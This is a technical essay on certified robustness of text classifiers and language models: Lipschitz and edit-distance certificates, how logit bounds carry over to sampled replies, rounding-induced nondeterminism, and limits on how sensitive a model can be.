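A certificate that covers swapping one token for any other also covers every prompt of the same length. For 20 tokens, about a million prompts differ from the original by one swap, but the certificate would have to cover all 10^94 prompts of that length, and the model would have to give the same top token after each of them. If the top token differs between even two 20-token prompts, the model cannot have such a certificate for any prompt of that length, however small its Lipschitz constant is.

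Some token embeddings are closer together than others, so a guarantee can cover swaps between near neighbours. Under the max-token norm, a radius of 0.5 covers every prompt made by replacing any number of tokens with neighbours within 0.5. If each token has five such neighbours, a 20-token prompt has 6^20, or about 3.7 quadrillion, covered variants, including the original. The norm suits changes that replace many tokens with near neighbours, but it is a poor fit for replacing a single token with any other.

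Norms that grow with the number of tokens changed avoid the dilemma. If each swap moves one token by 1.4, then swapping every token in a 100-token prompt moves the prompt by 140 when we add the distances, and by 14 in Euclidean length. In either norm, a radius of 1.5 covers any one swap but not two.

Changing the norm does not by itself tighten the guarantee, however. The largest distance at any position is never greater than the sum of the distances, so a network with a bound of 10 in the max-token norm also has a bound of 10 when we sum the distances. That bound still allows one swap to move the logits by 14. To tighten it, we need a new calculation that proves one token has less influence than all of them together.

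In a plain average of 100 vectors, moving all of them by 1.4 can move the average by 1.4, but moving only one of them by 1.4 shifts the average by at most 0.014. Attention is a weighted average that can put almost all its weight on one token. If every position in the text attends almost entirely to the token that changed, a change of 1.4 at one position becomes a change of about 1.4 at all 100, or about 14 in Euclidean length. This helps explain why the limit that Castin and colleagues proved for attention grows with the square root of the number of tokens.

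The 10-Lipschitz model is an exception, because its attention can't concentrate on any one token in a long text. If the scores in each head stay between −1 and 1, as the design intends, no token in a text of 1,000 can get more than about 0.7 percent of the attention at the last position. Swapping an earlier token can then change the first attention layer's output there by at most 0.005, whereas the max-token calculation allows a change of 1.4. A calculation that tracked each token's influence separately could probably certify many of this model's predictions against a swap early in a long prompt. But this would work only because the model can barely use any particular earlier word, which may be one reason its predictions are so poor.

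### Counting edits instead

Adding up distances position by position works for swaps but not for insertions. If a user adds a word at the start of a prompt, every later token shifts by one place, so the sum counts almost the whole text as changed, while edit distance counts one change.

In *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025) built a Lipschitz certificate on edit distance, also called Levenshtein distance. Their method, LipsLev, applies to classifiers that read text one character at a time. It computes an upper bound, G, on how much a single edit can change the gap between two classes' scores. If the gap is 7 and G is 3, no two edits can change the answer.

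Edit distance is defined for characters, but the layers inside a network pass along sequences of vectors. Abad Rocamora and colleagues therefore measure those sequences with the ERP distance (edit distance with real penalty), which Chen and Ng introduced in 2004. It pairs up the vectors of two sequences in order and may leave some unpaired. Each pair adds the distance between its two vectors to a total, each unpaired vector adds its length, and the ERP distance is the lowest possible total. For the sequences (3, 5) and (5), the lowest total is 3, which comes from leaving the 3 unpaired and matching the fives. Comparing the sequences by position, with a zero to fill the gap, would give |3 − 5| + |5 − 0| = 7.

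Each part of the network then gets its own constant:

- For the embedding table, it is the length of the longest embedding or the largest distance between two embeddings, whichever is greater, because one edit inserts, deletes or replaces one character.
- A convolutional layer looks at a sliding window of, say, ten characters and applies a separate matrix to each place in the window. Its constant is the sum of the ten matrix norms, since each character appears in ten windows.
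- The ReLU function and the step that adds up the vectors over the whole text each have constant 1.
- For the last matrix, it is the size of the difference between the weights of the two classes.

G is the product of these constants. During training, LipsLev divides each layer's output by that layer's constant, which keeps G at or below 1. The number of edits the certificate covers is then the gap in scores, rounded down.

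A penalty on G worked less well than this strict limit. On SST-2, a set of film-review sentences labelled positive or negative, an unconstrained model got 87.2 percent right with G at 129, and LipsLev certified none of its answers. With the strict limit, accuracy fell to 66.6 percent, and LipsLev certified 7.2 percent of the sentences against one edit. With a heavy penalty, it certified 34.1 percent, but accuracy was 57.5 percent, close to the 55.7 percent that a classifier would score by always giving the same answer.

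The main result comes from AG-News, a collection of short news items sorted by topic. The best model classified 74.80 percent of the items correctly. LipsLev certified 38.80 percent against one edit and 13.93 percent against two, and took about a hundredth of a second per item.

### Checking every edit

A certificate is easier to judge for text because an item has a finite number of neighbours at one edit, so a program can try them all. Abad Rocamora and colleagues tried up to 85,686 variants per AG-News item, which took about 29 seconds per item. They found that 62.07 percent of the answers were correct and survived every possible edit, and LipsLev certified about five eighths of those. Two edits give too many variants to try, but the strongest attack the researchers ran left 46.47 percent of answers correct. The true figure for two edits therefore lies between the 13.93 percent that LipsLev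 certified and 46.47 percent.

The same brute-force check is feasible for a small language model. A prompt of 1,000 tokens has about 50 million variants with one substituted token, which makes 50 billion tokens to process. The tuned baseline that Newhouse and colleagues started from trains on 0.7 billion tokens in three minutes on eight H100 chips. At that speed, checking one prompt takes about three and a half hours and requires no Lipschitz bound. Checking two substitutions would take about 10,000 years. A certificate that measures distance in edits would therefore save a lot of time at distance 1, but it would prove things that are infeasible to check by brute force only at distance 2 and beyond.

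LipsLev so far covers only convolutional classifiers, not language models, and its main results come from models with a single convolutional layer. When Abad Rocamora and colleagues tried two to four layers, both ordinary and certified accuracy fell. For transformers, they point out that attention has no global Lipschitz bound and that tokenizers would need their own Lipschitz constant. The tokenizer matters because a long word may be one token when spelled correctly and five when it contains a typo. One wrong letter can then require five token edits (one substitution and four insertions), which a certificate for two token edits would not cover.

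### Synonym lists and random deletion

Most earlier certificates for text covered only a narrow set of changes rather than arbitrary edits. In 2019, Jia and colleagues allowed each word to be replaced only by a synonym from a short list. For each position, their method finds the smallest box that contains the embeddings of the word and its synonyms, then passes the box through the network, so that every number inside the network becomes an interval. If one input lies between 0 and 1 and another between 2 and 3, their sum lies between 2 and 4. If the lower bound on the correct class's score is above the upper bound on every other class's score, no combination of the listed synonyms can change the answer. Others have since extended synonym certificates to transformer classifiers.

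This method depends on the synonym list. Abad Rocamora and colleagues note that if any character can change into any other at any position, the box around the embeddings contains every sentence of that length. The same dilemma arises with the max-token norm. The list also limits the guarantee to the substitutions it contains, and an attacker can use others.

A narrow definition helps by greatly reducing the number of possible variants. Also in 2019, Po-Sen Huang and colleagues allowed characters to change only into nearby ones on an English keyboard. An AG-News item then had at most 722 variants with one change, compared with 85,686 under unrestricted edits.

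Smoothing over text accepts a wider range of changes and needs no knowledge of the network's internals. RS-Del (Huang et al., 2023) deletes characters at random from many copies of a text, classifies each copy, and combines the results. If it deletes each character with probability 0.9, it has a 90 percent chance of deleting any one changed character, and the copy is then no different from one made from the original. One edit can therefore change the probability of any answer by at most 0.1, and k edits can change it by at most 1 − 0.9^k. With two classes, an answer with probability above 0.6 is guaranteed to survive one edit, and an answer above 0.69 is guaranteed to survive two. The bound cannot guarantee any answer against seven edits, because 1 − 0.9^7 is more than 0.5.

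The next table compares the methods at one edit, on the models that Abad Rocamora and colleagues trained with Euclidean norms. Except for ordinary accuracy, each figure is the percentage of texts that the model classifies correctly and the method certifies. The third column gives the exact percentage, found by trying every edit. For the fourth column, the researchers adapted the interval method to insertions and deletions.

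| Test set | Ordinary accuracy | Every edit tried | Intervals | LipsLev | Random deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG-News (topics) | 74.8 | 62.1 | 29.1 | 38.8 | 4.6 |
| SST-2 (film-review sentences) | 70.0 | 48.8 | 16.1 | 14.6 | 22.4 |
| IMDB (whole film reviews) | 60.6 | 46.7 | 37.6 | 8.7 | 33.7 |
| Fake-News (articles) | 98.0 | 88.7 | 87.3 | 87.3 | 62.7 |

No method is best in every case. The interval method does best on IMDB, but it runs part of the network on every edited text, so it takes slightly longer and proves less than trying all the edits. LipsLev is by far the fastest. Random deletion takes one to two seconds per text. Its guarantee holds with 95 percent confidence and applies to the combined vote over the copies, not to the original classifier.

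The comparison is probably unfair to random deletion. Abad Rocamora and colleagues applied it to classifiers they had trained for LipsLev, which naturally do poorly on text with nine tenths of its characters missing because they were never trained on such text. With random deletion, accuracy on AG-News fell to 48.2 percent before anyone made an edit. On IMDB, the certified share had a standard deviation of 27 points across the three training runs.

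All these tasks have only a few classes. The certificates also tend to be stronger on longer texts. On AG-News, the texts that LipsLev certified averaged 259 characters, and the others averaged 228. On the Fake-News articles, a version of LipsLev still certified about 4 percent against ten edits. Abad Rocamora and colleagues suggest that one character matters less to the meaning of a longer text. The network's design may also contribute, because the network adds up evidence over the whole text while the effect of one edit stays capped.

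### Should one edit be harmless?

A change too faint to see doesn't turn a picture of a cat into a picture of a dog, so an image classifier that changes its answer is making a mistake. In text, people can see every edit, and some edits reverse the meaning. Changing one letter turns "The cable is now safe to touch" into "The cable is not safe to touch."

Suppose a model correctly judges a sentence to mean that a cable is safe, and a single edit would make the sentence mean the opposite. A proof that no single edit can change the model's answer then also proves that the model is wrong about the edited sentence. A certificate for one edit is therefore useful only where every text one edit away should get the same answer. This is often true for sorting news by topic, since an article about football is still about football if somebody inserts "not". It is much less often true for sentiment or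 for instructions. It is constantly false for next-token prediction, where the model's answer after "The capital of France is" has to change if "Italy" replaces "France".

A single limit per edit also makes harmless edits harder to certify. Suppose the model gives "safe" a probability of 95 percent in the first sentence and 5 percent in the second, with "unsafe" as the only alternative. The lead of "safe" over "unsafe" then falls from 2.94 to −2.94, so any valid limit per edit must be at least about 5.9. The limit has to be this large to allow the model's correct response to "not", but it also applies to typos. Certifying an answer against one typo would therefore require a lead above 5.9, or a probability above 99.7 percent.

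One solution is to give edits different weights. Inserting a token adds the length of its embedding to the ERP distance. If "not" had length 1 and a comma had length 0.01, a Lipschitz bound of 5.9 would allow inserting "not" to reverse the answer, but inserting a comma could change the lead by at most 0.059. LipsLev loses this distinction when it converts the distance to a count of edits, because it treats every edit as if it were the largest possible one. A certificate stated in ERP distance could keep the distinction, but the model would have to learn suitable embeddings.

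Synonym lists do something similar by hand, assigning a distance of zero to substitutions on the list and infinity to all others. Neither approach can handle a character whose importance depends on its position. An extra full stop is harmless at the end of most sentences, but one between the digits of "take 10 mg" changes it to "take 1.0 mg", a tenth of the dose.

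## From a bound on the logits to a statement about generated text

Even if a certificate covers some change to the input, such as a slight adjustment to an image or an uploaded vector, it limits only the logits of a single forward pass. A reply contains hundreds of tokens, each sampled from a new set of logits. A few steps of probability theory extend the bound to the whole reply, using only δ, the most that any single logit can change.

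### One token

The odds of sampling the next token from any given set, such as the tokens that could begin a refusal, equal the sum of e^z over that set divided by the same sum over all other tokens, where z is a token's logit. If no logit moves by more than δ, each sum changes by at most a factor of e^δ, so the odds change by at most a factor of e^(2δ).

A given change in the odds moves a probability most when the probability starts just below one half and ends equally far above it. In the worst case the odds rise from e^(−δ) to e^δ, and the probability rises by

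1/(1 + e^(−δ)) − 1/(1 + e^δ) = tanh(δ/2).

This works for every set of tokens, so the total variation distance between the two next-token distributions is at most tanh(δ/2). That distance is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one event. For small δ, the limit is about δ/2. With δ = 0.1, no event's probability can change by more than 5 percentage points. With δ = 3, the limit is 91 points, which rules out very little.

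*Hyperbolic contractivity and the Hilbert metric on probability measures* (Cohen and Fausti, 2023) proves a more general inequality of this kind and shows that it is sharp. For softmax outputs, the bound depends on the difference between the largest and smallest logit changes, so raising every logit by the same amount has no effect.

The limit assumes that the program samples from the full softmax distribution. Many programs first divide the logits by a temperature, and a temperature of 0.5 doubles δ. Others keep only the most likely tokens, which can break the guarantee. Suppose a program keeps the top two tokens, and the three most likely have probabilities of 40 percent, almost exactly 30 percent and almost exactly 30 percent. A tiny change in the logits that swaps the ranks of the second and third tokens raises the chance of sampling the former third token from zero to about 43 percent.

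### A whole reply

To extend the limit to a whole reply, we can imagine generating replies to the original and altered prompts together, with the random choices linked so that the replies match as often as possible. This is called a coupling. Suppose the next token is "yes" with probability 60 percent after one prompt and 50 percent after the other, and otherwise "no". We can choose "yes" for both replies 50 percent of the time, "no" for both 40 percent of the time, and "yes" for the first and "no" for the second the remaining 10 percent of the time. Each reply taken alone has the right probabilities, and the two differ 10 percent of the time, which equals the total variation distance.

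If the same limit δ holds at every step while the generated texts agree, each step keeps them in agreement with probability at least 1 − tanh(δ/2). The chance that they differ anywhere in the first T tokens is then at most

1 − (1 − tanh(δ/2))^T.

A real service does not link its random choices across runs, so two replies would usually differ even on the same prompt. The coupling is still useful because it limits how much the probabilities of replies can differ between two prompts. If the linked replies match 90 percent of the time, then no property of the reply, such as containing an insult, can be more than 10 percentage points more likely after one prompt than after the other.

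For small δ, the formula is close to T·δ/2, so the risks from the separate steps roughly add up. The Lipschitz constant does not multiply at each step, because when both runs sample the same token, they append the same embedding vector and the small difference in their logits goes no further. At the next step, the two inputs still differ only in the prompt, by the same distance as before. The vectors that the network has stored for earlier tokens may differ slightly, but a bound on the full forward pass already accounts for that. The argument needs a bound that holds for texts of every length, as the max-token bound by Newhouse and colleagues does.

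The Lipschitz constant can multiply with each step in systems that feed back a vector instead of a chosen token. Jones (2026), in *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback*, studied loops in which a model reads the probability-weighted average of its own next-token embeddings. Depending on the settings, these loops either settle into repeating text or become chaotic, meaning that small differences grow from step to step. A difference that grows by 10 percent per step becomes 10^16 times larger in under 400 steps. Jones ran Qwen2.5-0.5B in 64-bit arithmetic and changed only how the software grouped requests into batches, which affects only the rounding. The text changed in 173 of 192 chaotic loops and in 7 of 192 repeating ones.

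In ordinary generation, the guarantee ends at the first token on which the two runs differ. From then on their inputs are a full token apart, and at that distance even the 10-Lipschitz model's bound rules out almost nothing. The two replies may still give the same answer in slightly different words, but the bound cannot establish this.

### How small the change has to be

To guarantee 90 percent agreement over 1,000 tokens, the total variation distance at each step can be at most about 0.0001, so each logit can change by at most δ ≈ 0.0002. Because the 10-Lipschitz model's bound is in RMS norm, a single logit can change by up to 2,240 times as much as the embeddings. The embeddings can therefore change by only about 10^−7 in RMS norm, while those of unrelated tokens are about 1.4 apart.

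Storing the embeddings as 32-bit numbers changes them by at most 6 × 10^−8, which the guarantee covers, but it covers little more than that. BF16, a 16-bit format common in language models, can change them by 0.004, about 40,000 times more than the guarantee allows. Storing each entry of the embedding table as one of 256 values changes the logits by at most 0.16 in RMS norm, but a single logit could still move by 36, so the bound guarantees nothing about the generated text.

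The factor of 2,240 is partly an artefact of the norm. But even if no logit could move by more than 10 times the change in the embeddings, the allowed change would be about 0.00002, which is still tens of thousands of times smaller than the distance between tokens.

The step-by-step coupling is also more pessimistic than it needs to be. A better limit follows from work on differential privacy, a field that studies how much one person's data can affect a program's output. Rogers and Steinke (2021), in *A Better Privacy Analysis of the Exponential Mechanism*, analyse a method of random selection that has the same form as softmax. Applied to a language model, their theorem limits the average log-ratio between a token's old and new probabilities (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) to δ²/2. These averages add up over the tokens, and Pinsker's inequality converts the total into a total variation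 distance of at most

δ·√T / 2

for the whole reply. The distance grows with the square root of the length because a text that gains probability at some steps tends to lose it at others. For 1,000 tokens and 90 percent agreement, δ can now be 0.006 instead of 0.0002. To reach that agreement, we have to link the two replies as whole texts instead of one token at a time. The embeddings may then move by about 3 × 10^−6, which is still half a million times less than the distance between unrelated tokens.

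### Greedy decoding

With greedy decoding, the program picks the token with the highest logit. As in a classifier's certificate, the choice stays the same as long as the margin is above 2δ. Du, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, also state that the choice changes if and only if another token's logit rises, relative to the top token's, by more than the initial gap between them.

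The two replies are therefore identical for as long as every margin stays above 2δ. Anyone can check this after a single run by recording the smallest margin. If it was 0.01 over 1,000 tokens, every change that moves the logits by less than 0.005 is guaranteed to give the same 1,000 tokens. Length matters only because a longer reply has more chances to include a near-tie. This can be a better guarantee than the one for sampling, where linking the tokens one at a time would allow a δ of only 0.0002 for a 90 percent chance that all 1,000 tokens match.

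However, the guarantee fails if the top two tokens are nearly tied at even one step. Suppose their logits are 7.0001 and 7. Changing each logit by 0.0001 barely affects the tokens' probabilities under sampling, but under greedy decoding it can raise the second token's probability from 0 to 1, and the model then continues from different text. The probabilities of greedy replies therefore have no finite Lipschitz constant with respect to the input.

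### Rare bad outputs

A limit in percentage points does not help with very rare outputs, which are often the ones that matter for safety. If a model gives dangerous instructions once in a million replies, a bound of 0.1 on total variation distance would still allow it to give them in 10 percent of replies to a slightly altered prompt.

A limit on ratios is more useful. Rogers and Steinke show that the log-ratios between old and new probabilities all lie in one interval, whose length here is 2δ, and that the interval contains zero. So no token's probability can change by more than a factor of e^(2δ). The probability of a whole text is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so it changes by at most a factor of

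e^(2δT).

The same factor applies to the probability of any set of texts, such as the set of all dangerous texts. With δ = 0.0002 and T = 1,000, the factor is about 1.5, so a rate of one in a million can rise to at most 1.5 in a million.

A bound on the logits lets a tester extend a measurement at one prompt to nearby inputs. If the tester samples about three million replies to that prompt and none is dangerous, they can be 95 percent confident that the rate of dangerous replies is below one in a million. The bound then implies a similar rate for every input within the radius, including untested ones.

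The simple factor becomes useless quickly as δ grows. With δ = 0.006 it is about 163,000, which would let a rate of one in a million rise to 16 percent. But a text can gain that much only if every one of its tokens gains the maximum, and a token can gain the maximum only if its probability is close to zero. The theorem by Rogers and Steinke takes this into account. Combined with Hölder's inequality, it implies that an event with probability q at one prompt has a probability of at most

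exp(−(√ln(1/q) − δ·√(T/2))²)

at the other, provided the first term in the brackets is larger than the second. With δ = 0.006, a rate of one in a million can rise to at most 2.7 in a million.

This is probably the most valuable thing a Lipschitz bound could establish about generated text. It currently applies only to inputs that an attacker can adjust continuously, because the 10-Lipschitz model's radius is far too small to include another text.

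### What rounding does to long outputs

Nobody has tested these limits on a language model with an enforced bound, but there is plenty of evidence about tiny disturbances in ordinary models, because computers introduce them by rounding. Rounding can make a sum depend on the order of the additions. In BF16, the next representable number after 1 is about 1.0078. Adding 0.0016 and 0.0027 first gives 0.0043, and adding 1 to that gives 1.0078 after rounding. Adding 0.0016 to 1 first gives 1 after rounding, and adding 0.0027 to that gives 1 again.

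The order of the additions can depend on other people's requests, because a server processes requests in batches and the batch size can affect the order. A graphics chip that repeats the same matrix multiplication on the same data gives identical results, as a demonstration in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, by the AI company Thinking Machines, shows. In a passage that the programmer Simon Willison quotes, the company names varying load, which changes the batch size, as the main reason why services give different replies to the same prompt. According to *The Unseen Variable*, a summary of this work, Qwen3-235B produced 80 different texts in 1,000 greedy replies to one prompt. With software that keeps the order of the additions the same, all 1,000 replies were identical.

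Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, measured the effect on longer outputs. They ran greedy decoding in 12 settings that differed only in the type of chip, the number of chips and the batch size. With DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a model that reasons at length before it answers, the texts diverged on more than 90 percent of the problems in a mathematics test in BF16, compared with 2.2 percent in 32-bit arithmetic.

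On AIME'24, a set of 30 competition problems, the same model's accuracy in BF16 had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points, or nearly three problems, across the settings. Its answers to a given problem varied in length by about 9,200 tokens. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which writes shorter answers, the figures were 1.7 points and 211 tokens.

An example from Yuan and colleagues shows how large the disturbances can be. In one setting, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75 percent and "have" 43.91 percent. In another, the two were almost tied at 46.6 percent, with "have" just ahead. The difference between their logits had changed by about 0.125, so at least one of the logits must have moved by 0.06 or more. That is about 300 times the δ that the step-by-step argument allows for 90 percent agreement over 1,000 tokens.

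Du and colleagues compared BF16 with FP16, a more precise 16-bit format, on the same chip. Across six models with 1.1 to 7 billion parameters, between 49 and 100 percent of prompts gave different greedy outputs. For TinyLlama, the smallest model and the one they examined most closely, outputs diverged on 59 of 100 school mathematics problems. In 30 of those 59, the top two tokens were exactly tied at the first difference. Where the outputs agreed, the median margin was 5.9. Switching formats typically changed a logit by 0.026.

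To test this explanation, Du and colleagues recomputed the last matrix multiplication in 32-bit arithmetic whenever the margin fell below 0.001, which happened at about 1 percent of steps. This raised the share of identical outputs from 41 to 63 percent. In 29 of the 59 diverging cases, the margin was above that threshold, so near-ties in the original run do not explain every divergence. They attribute those 29 cases to errors that had built up earlier in the computation.

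Islam, Villarreal and colleagues (2026), in *Numerical Instability and Chaos*, made microscopic changes directly to the embeddings in Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-OSS-20B. Most changes left the network's final vector exactly as it was, but a few made it jump. They then adjusted the embeddings of "The capital of France is" until the top two tokens were nearly tied, and tried a fine grid of changes of up to 10^−8 in each of two directions. The top token differed in about 16 percent of pairs of neighbouring grid points. This shows that the running program can jump where the exact function would be smooth, so a certificate for greedy decoding has to subtract the rounding error from the margin. Because they chose the near-tie deliberately, the result does not show how often such points occur in normal use.

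Different texts often lead to the same result. On a set of programming problems, Du and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-3B wrote identical text in both formats only 26 percent of the time, but the two programs either both passed or both failed on 98 percent of the problems. On school mathematics, 19 of the same model's 100 answers switched between right and wrong, while its total score changed by one point. Any difference in wording counts as a failure in the coupling argument, so the argument cannot show that a model's answers are more stable than its text.

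### Bounds on chain-of-thought reasoning

Many models write out a series of reasoning steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. In experiments by Yuan and colleagues, the models that write long chains of thought were the least reproducible, which is consistent with a risk that accumulates with every token. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Bounds of Chain-of-Thought Robustness* that more reasoning steps reduce the effect of a change in the input, which appears to contradict this result.

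Their theory treats each reasoning step as a function f of the query x and of a vector h that the previous step produced. It assumes that

‖f(h₁, x₁) − f(h₂, x₂)‖ ≤ γ·‖h₁ − h₂‖ + C·‖x₁ − x₂‖,

with γ below 1, so that each step shrinks the difference it inherits. After many steps, the output has then moved by at most C/(1 − γ) times the change in the query. If the answer can tolerate an output change of R, it is safe against any change in the query up to R·(1 − γ)/C. With R and C equal to 1 and γ equal to 0.9, this radius is 0.1.

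These assumptions leave out the main difficulty, which is that a near-tie between tokens can make the generated text diverge suddenly. The theory passes a continuous vector from step to step and never picks a token, so this cannot happen in it. The theory also needs γ below 1, which Wang and colleagues do not prove for any of their four models. They estimate γ by fitting the formula to measured changes, as if the inequality were an equality. Such a fit describes typical behaviour rather than the worst case. For Llama-3.1-8B, the fitted value is 0.476 on one test and 0.014 on another, although a true bound would have to hold on both.

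Even if we grant the assumptions, the theorem does not show that more steps help. Both runs start from the same h, so the first output changes by at most C times the change in the query. The limits for the second and third steps are C·(1 + γ) and C·(1 + γ + γ²) times that change. With C = 1 and γ = 0.5, the three limits are 1, 1.5 and 1.75 times the change, rising towards 2 with more steps. The theorem also does not support Wang and colleagues' conclusion that even an infinitely long chain cannot remove the effect of a change, because it gives only an upper limit, and the effect could be zero even when that limit is not.

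The claim that longer reasoning helps therefore rests on Wang and colleagues' experiments. They gave each model between 11 and 29 differently worded instructions for the same questions and measured how much the final answers varied. They asked for between 1 and 16 reasoning steps, and the variation fell as the number of steps grew, then levelled off. This is consistent with the findings on rounding, because they compared final answers, and two chains of thought can diverge early and still reach the same one.

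## Does a good language model have to be sensitive?

The 145-million-parameter transformer with a Lipschitz bound of 10 predicts about half as many tokens correctly as the tuned baseline without a bound. Better methods might close this gap, but some of it could be permanent, because a single word can change what should come next, and a model that predicts text well has to respond to that word.

### Dividing the logits by the bound

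For a classifier, a Lipschitz bound of 1 need not reduce accuracy. Béthune, Boissin and colleagues (2021) point out in *Pay attention to your loss* that dividing the scores of a network with bound L by L gives a network with bound 1. The highest score stays the highest, so both networks give the same answer to every input. The certified radius also stays the same.

They also prove that a function with bound 1 can represent almost any division of the inputs into two classes. As in the theorem by Leino and colleagues, the score can be based on the distance to the boundary. They trained a network with bound 1 on CIFAR-100 images with random labels, which it could only memorize, and it reached 99.96 percent accuracy. A Lipschitz bound limits how steeply the scores change near the boundary, but not how intricate the boundary can be. The decision jumps at the boundary, so, as Brau and colleagues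 note, only the scores of a classifier can have a Lipschitz bound.

A language model that samples its text also needs the right probabilities, and these depend on the scale of the logits. Logits of 7, 4 and 2.5 for Paris, Lyon and Rome give Paris a probability of 94 percent. Dividing the logits by 10 reduces this to 42 percent. Greedy decoding would still pick Paris, but sampling would pick a wrong city more than half the time.

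Sampling at a temperature of 0.1 restores the original probabilities by multiplying the logits by 10, which also restores the original bound on how far they can move. Changing the temperature can therefore restore a model's confidence, but it can't make the sampled text more stable at the same confidence.

### Training under a cap

The rescaling argument shows that a good network with a small bound exists, but training may not find it. In *LiST*, Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues (2026) trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10 with different Lipschitz bounds. The third column of the table gives average confidence minus accuracy, in percentage points, and the last column gives certified robust accuracy at a radius of 36/255.

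| Lipschitz bound | Accuracy (%) | Confidence minus accuracy | Certified (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63.1 | −23.0 | 55.9 |
| 4 | 78.2 | −13.5 | 62.1 |
| 16 | 85.5 | −3.2 | 47.2 |
| 32 | 86.7 | +1.5 | 30.8 |
| 128 | 88.6 | +5.5 | 0.8 |
| none | 93.0 | +4.7 | – |

Dividing the scores of the network with bound 128 by 128 would lower its bound to 1 and leave its accuracy at 88.6 percent. Training directly at a bound of 1 gave 63.1 percent.

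Béthune and colleagues trace this kind of accuracy loss to the training objective. When the logits are confined to small values, the cross-entropy loss is nearly a straight line, so widening the margin on an easy example lowers it about as much as moving a hard example towards the correct side. Training may then produce a network that misclassifies a small group of examples in exchange for larger margins on a big one. Multiplying the logits by a suitable constant inside the loss fixes this. A small network with a Lipschitz bound of 1 reached 88.2 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10 this way.

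The multiplier has to be applied during training. Chiron and colleagues found that the best multiplier for their finished network with bound 1 was only about 1.85, and applying it could not change any of that network's answers. Their method adjusts the bound after every pass through the data, loosening it when the network is underconfident and tightening it when the network is overconfident. On CIFAR-10, the bound settled near 35 wherever it started. With only 1,000 training images it settled near 5, so the right bound depends on the data. Nobody has published an equivalent figure for text.

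Without a cap, training with cross-entropy loss can raise the Lipschitz constant for no benefit. Béthune and colleagues prove that if a network's cross-entropy loss on a fixed training set approaches zero, its Lipschitz constant must grow without limit. In one of their experiments on handwritten digits, the spectral norm of the weights grew fivefold while accuracy stayed around 99 percent. This applies less to a language model trained on each text only once, because its loss can't approach zero when several continuations are plausible.

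The 10-Lipschitz transformer already multiplies its logits by 8, so its poor accuracy is not due to a missing multiplier. A larger multiplier might still help, and multiplying by 80 instead would raise the bound only to 100.

### How steep a model of text has to be

Chiron and colleagues add that a low Lipschitz bound forces a network to be underconfident wherever the correct probabilities change sharply between nearby inputs. Such changes are common in text. Suppose a model gives Paris 99 percent and Rome 0.1 percent after "The capital of France is", and the reverse when "Italy" replaces "France". The logit for Paris minus the logit for Rome then has to fall from 6.9 to −6.9. If the embeddings of the two country names are 1.4 apart, this difference has a slope of about 10, which a bound of 5 on each logit is enough to allow.

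Arithmetic also requires a model to be sensitive to small changes in its input. The value of 2 + 2 × (5 − 1) + 3 is 13, and changing the 5 to a 6 makes it 15. *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (2025) studies a task in which the model has to find a path through a graph to a named target. Changing the one token that names the target changes the whole answer.

The standard extreme case of sensitivity is parity, the task of deciding whether a string of zeros and ones contains an even number of ones. Flipping any one symbol reverses the answer. Stacked negations work the same way. "It is false that it is false that the cable is safe" means that the cable is safe, and adding another "it is false that" reverses the meaning.

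Computing the parity of a bit string doesn't need a larger Lipschitz constant than much simpler tasks. Suppose a model must answer with a logit of 3 for "even" and −3 for "odd", and the embeddings of 0 and 1 are 1.4 apart. Flipping one bit has to move the logit by 6, so the constant must be at least about 4.3. A model that only reports whether the first bit is a 1, with the same confidence, needs the same constant. Parity is harder because every position matters, but a global bound in the max-token norm doesn't reflect how many positions matter.

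We can also work out a constant that is large enough for any task on text. Suppose all logits lie between −15 and 15 and the two closest token embeddings are 0.1 apart. Two different prompts of the same length are then at least 0.1 apart, so a slope of 300 covers any change in any logit. The function

F(x) = the smallest value of yᵢ + 300 · distance(x, xᵢ), over all prompts xᵢ,

has a Lipschitz bound of 300 and gives the required logit yᵢ at every prompt. A bound of 10^264 is therefore not something that language demands. At 300, however, the bound no longer rules out any behaviour on text within that range of logits. A bound that guarantees something about text has to be lower, and so has to exclude some functions that a model might have wanted to learn.

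The formula for F is no use for building a model because it needs one term for every possible prompt. Approximation theorems come closer to real networks. Béthune and colleagues cite a 2019 result by Cem Anil and colleagues that networks with bound 1 can approximate any single-output function with bound 1, provided the activation function sorts its inputs instead of cutting off negative ones. Furuya and colleagues prove a similar theorem for their short-step transformer. Neither theorem implies that a network of practical size is enough. A 145-million-parameter model might need a much steeper function than a model a thousand times larger, which could explain the accuracy lost under a tight bound.

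### How little one token can sway attention

Attention also limits a transformer's sensitivity in long texts. Hahn (2019), in *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models*, proved that replacing any one token except the last changes a transformer's final activation by at most a constant divided by the text's length. The proof assumes soft attention, which spreads its weight over all tokens. It also assumes that the layers and weights stay fixed as the text grows, and that the other parts of the network are Lipschitz.

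If every attention score lies between −A and A, no token can receive more than

1 / (1 + (n − 1)·e^(−2A))

of the attention. For large n this share shrinks like 1/n, and a fixed number of layers can magnify it only by a fixed factor. Two strings that differ in one symbol then give almost the same output, so on long strings the model can't confidently call one even and the other odd. Hahn concludes that its loss on parity approaches that of guessing.

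The constant makes this limit very weak at ordinary lengths. With A = 10, one token in a million-token text can still take 99.8 percent of the attention, and Kimi K2 allowed attention scores up to 100. Hahn points out that for any maximum length, some transformer solves parity perfectly, so the theorem is not conclusive about practical systems.

The theorem also limits a model's confidence but not its accuracy. In *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, Chiang and Cholak (2022) constructed a transformer that gets parity right on every string. They then used layer normalization to bring its loss as close to zero as they liked, which works because layer normalization can magnify a tiny difference.

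*Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (Kövér, Butoi and colleagues, 2026) showed that the limit applies again if layer normalization includes the usual small constant ε. On long enough strings, such a transformer can't answer any yes-or-no question with a fixed margin if a single symbol can ever change the answer. One such question is whether the first symbol is a 1, which transformers in the same paper learn reliably at moderate lengths. With ε at one millionth and 12 layers, the calculation allows magnification by about 10^72, so the limit would take effect only on strings of roughly that length.

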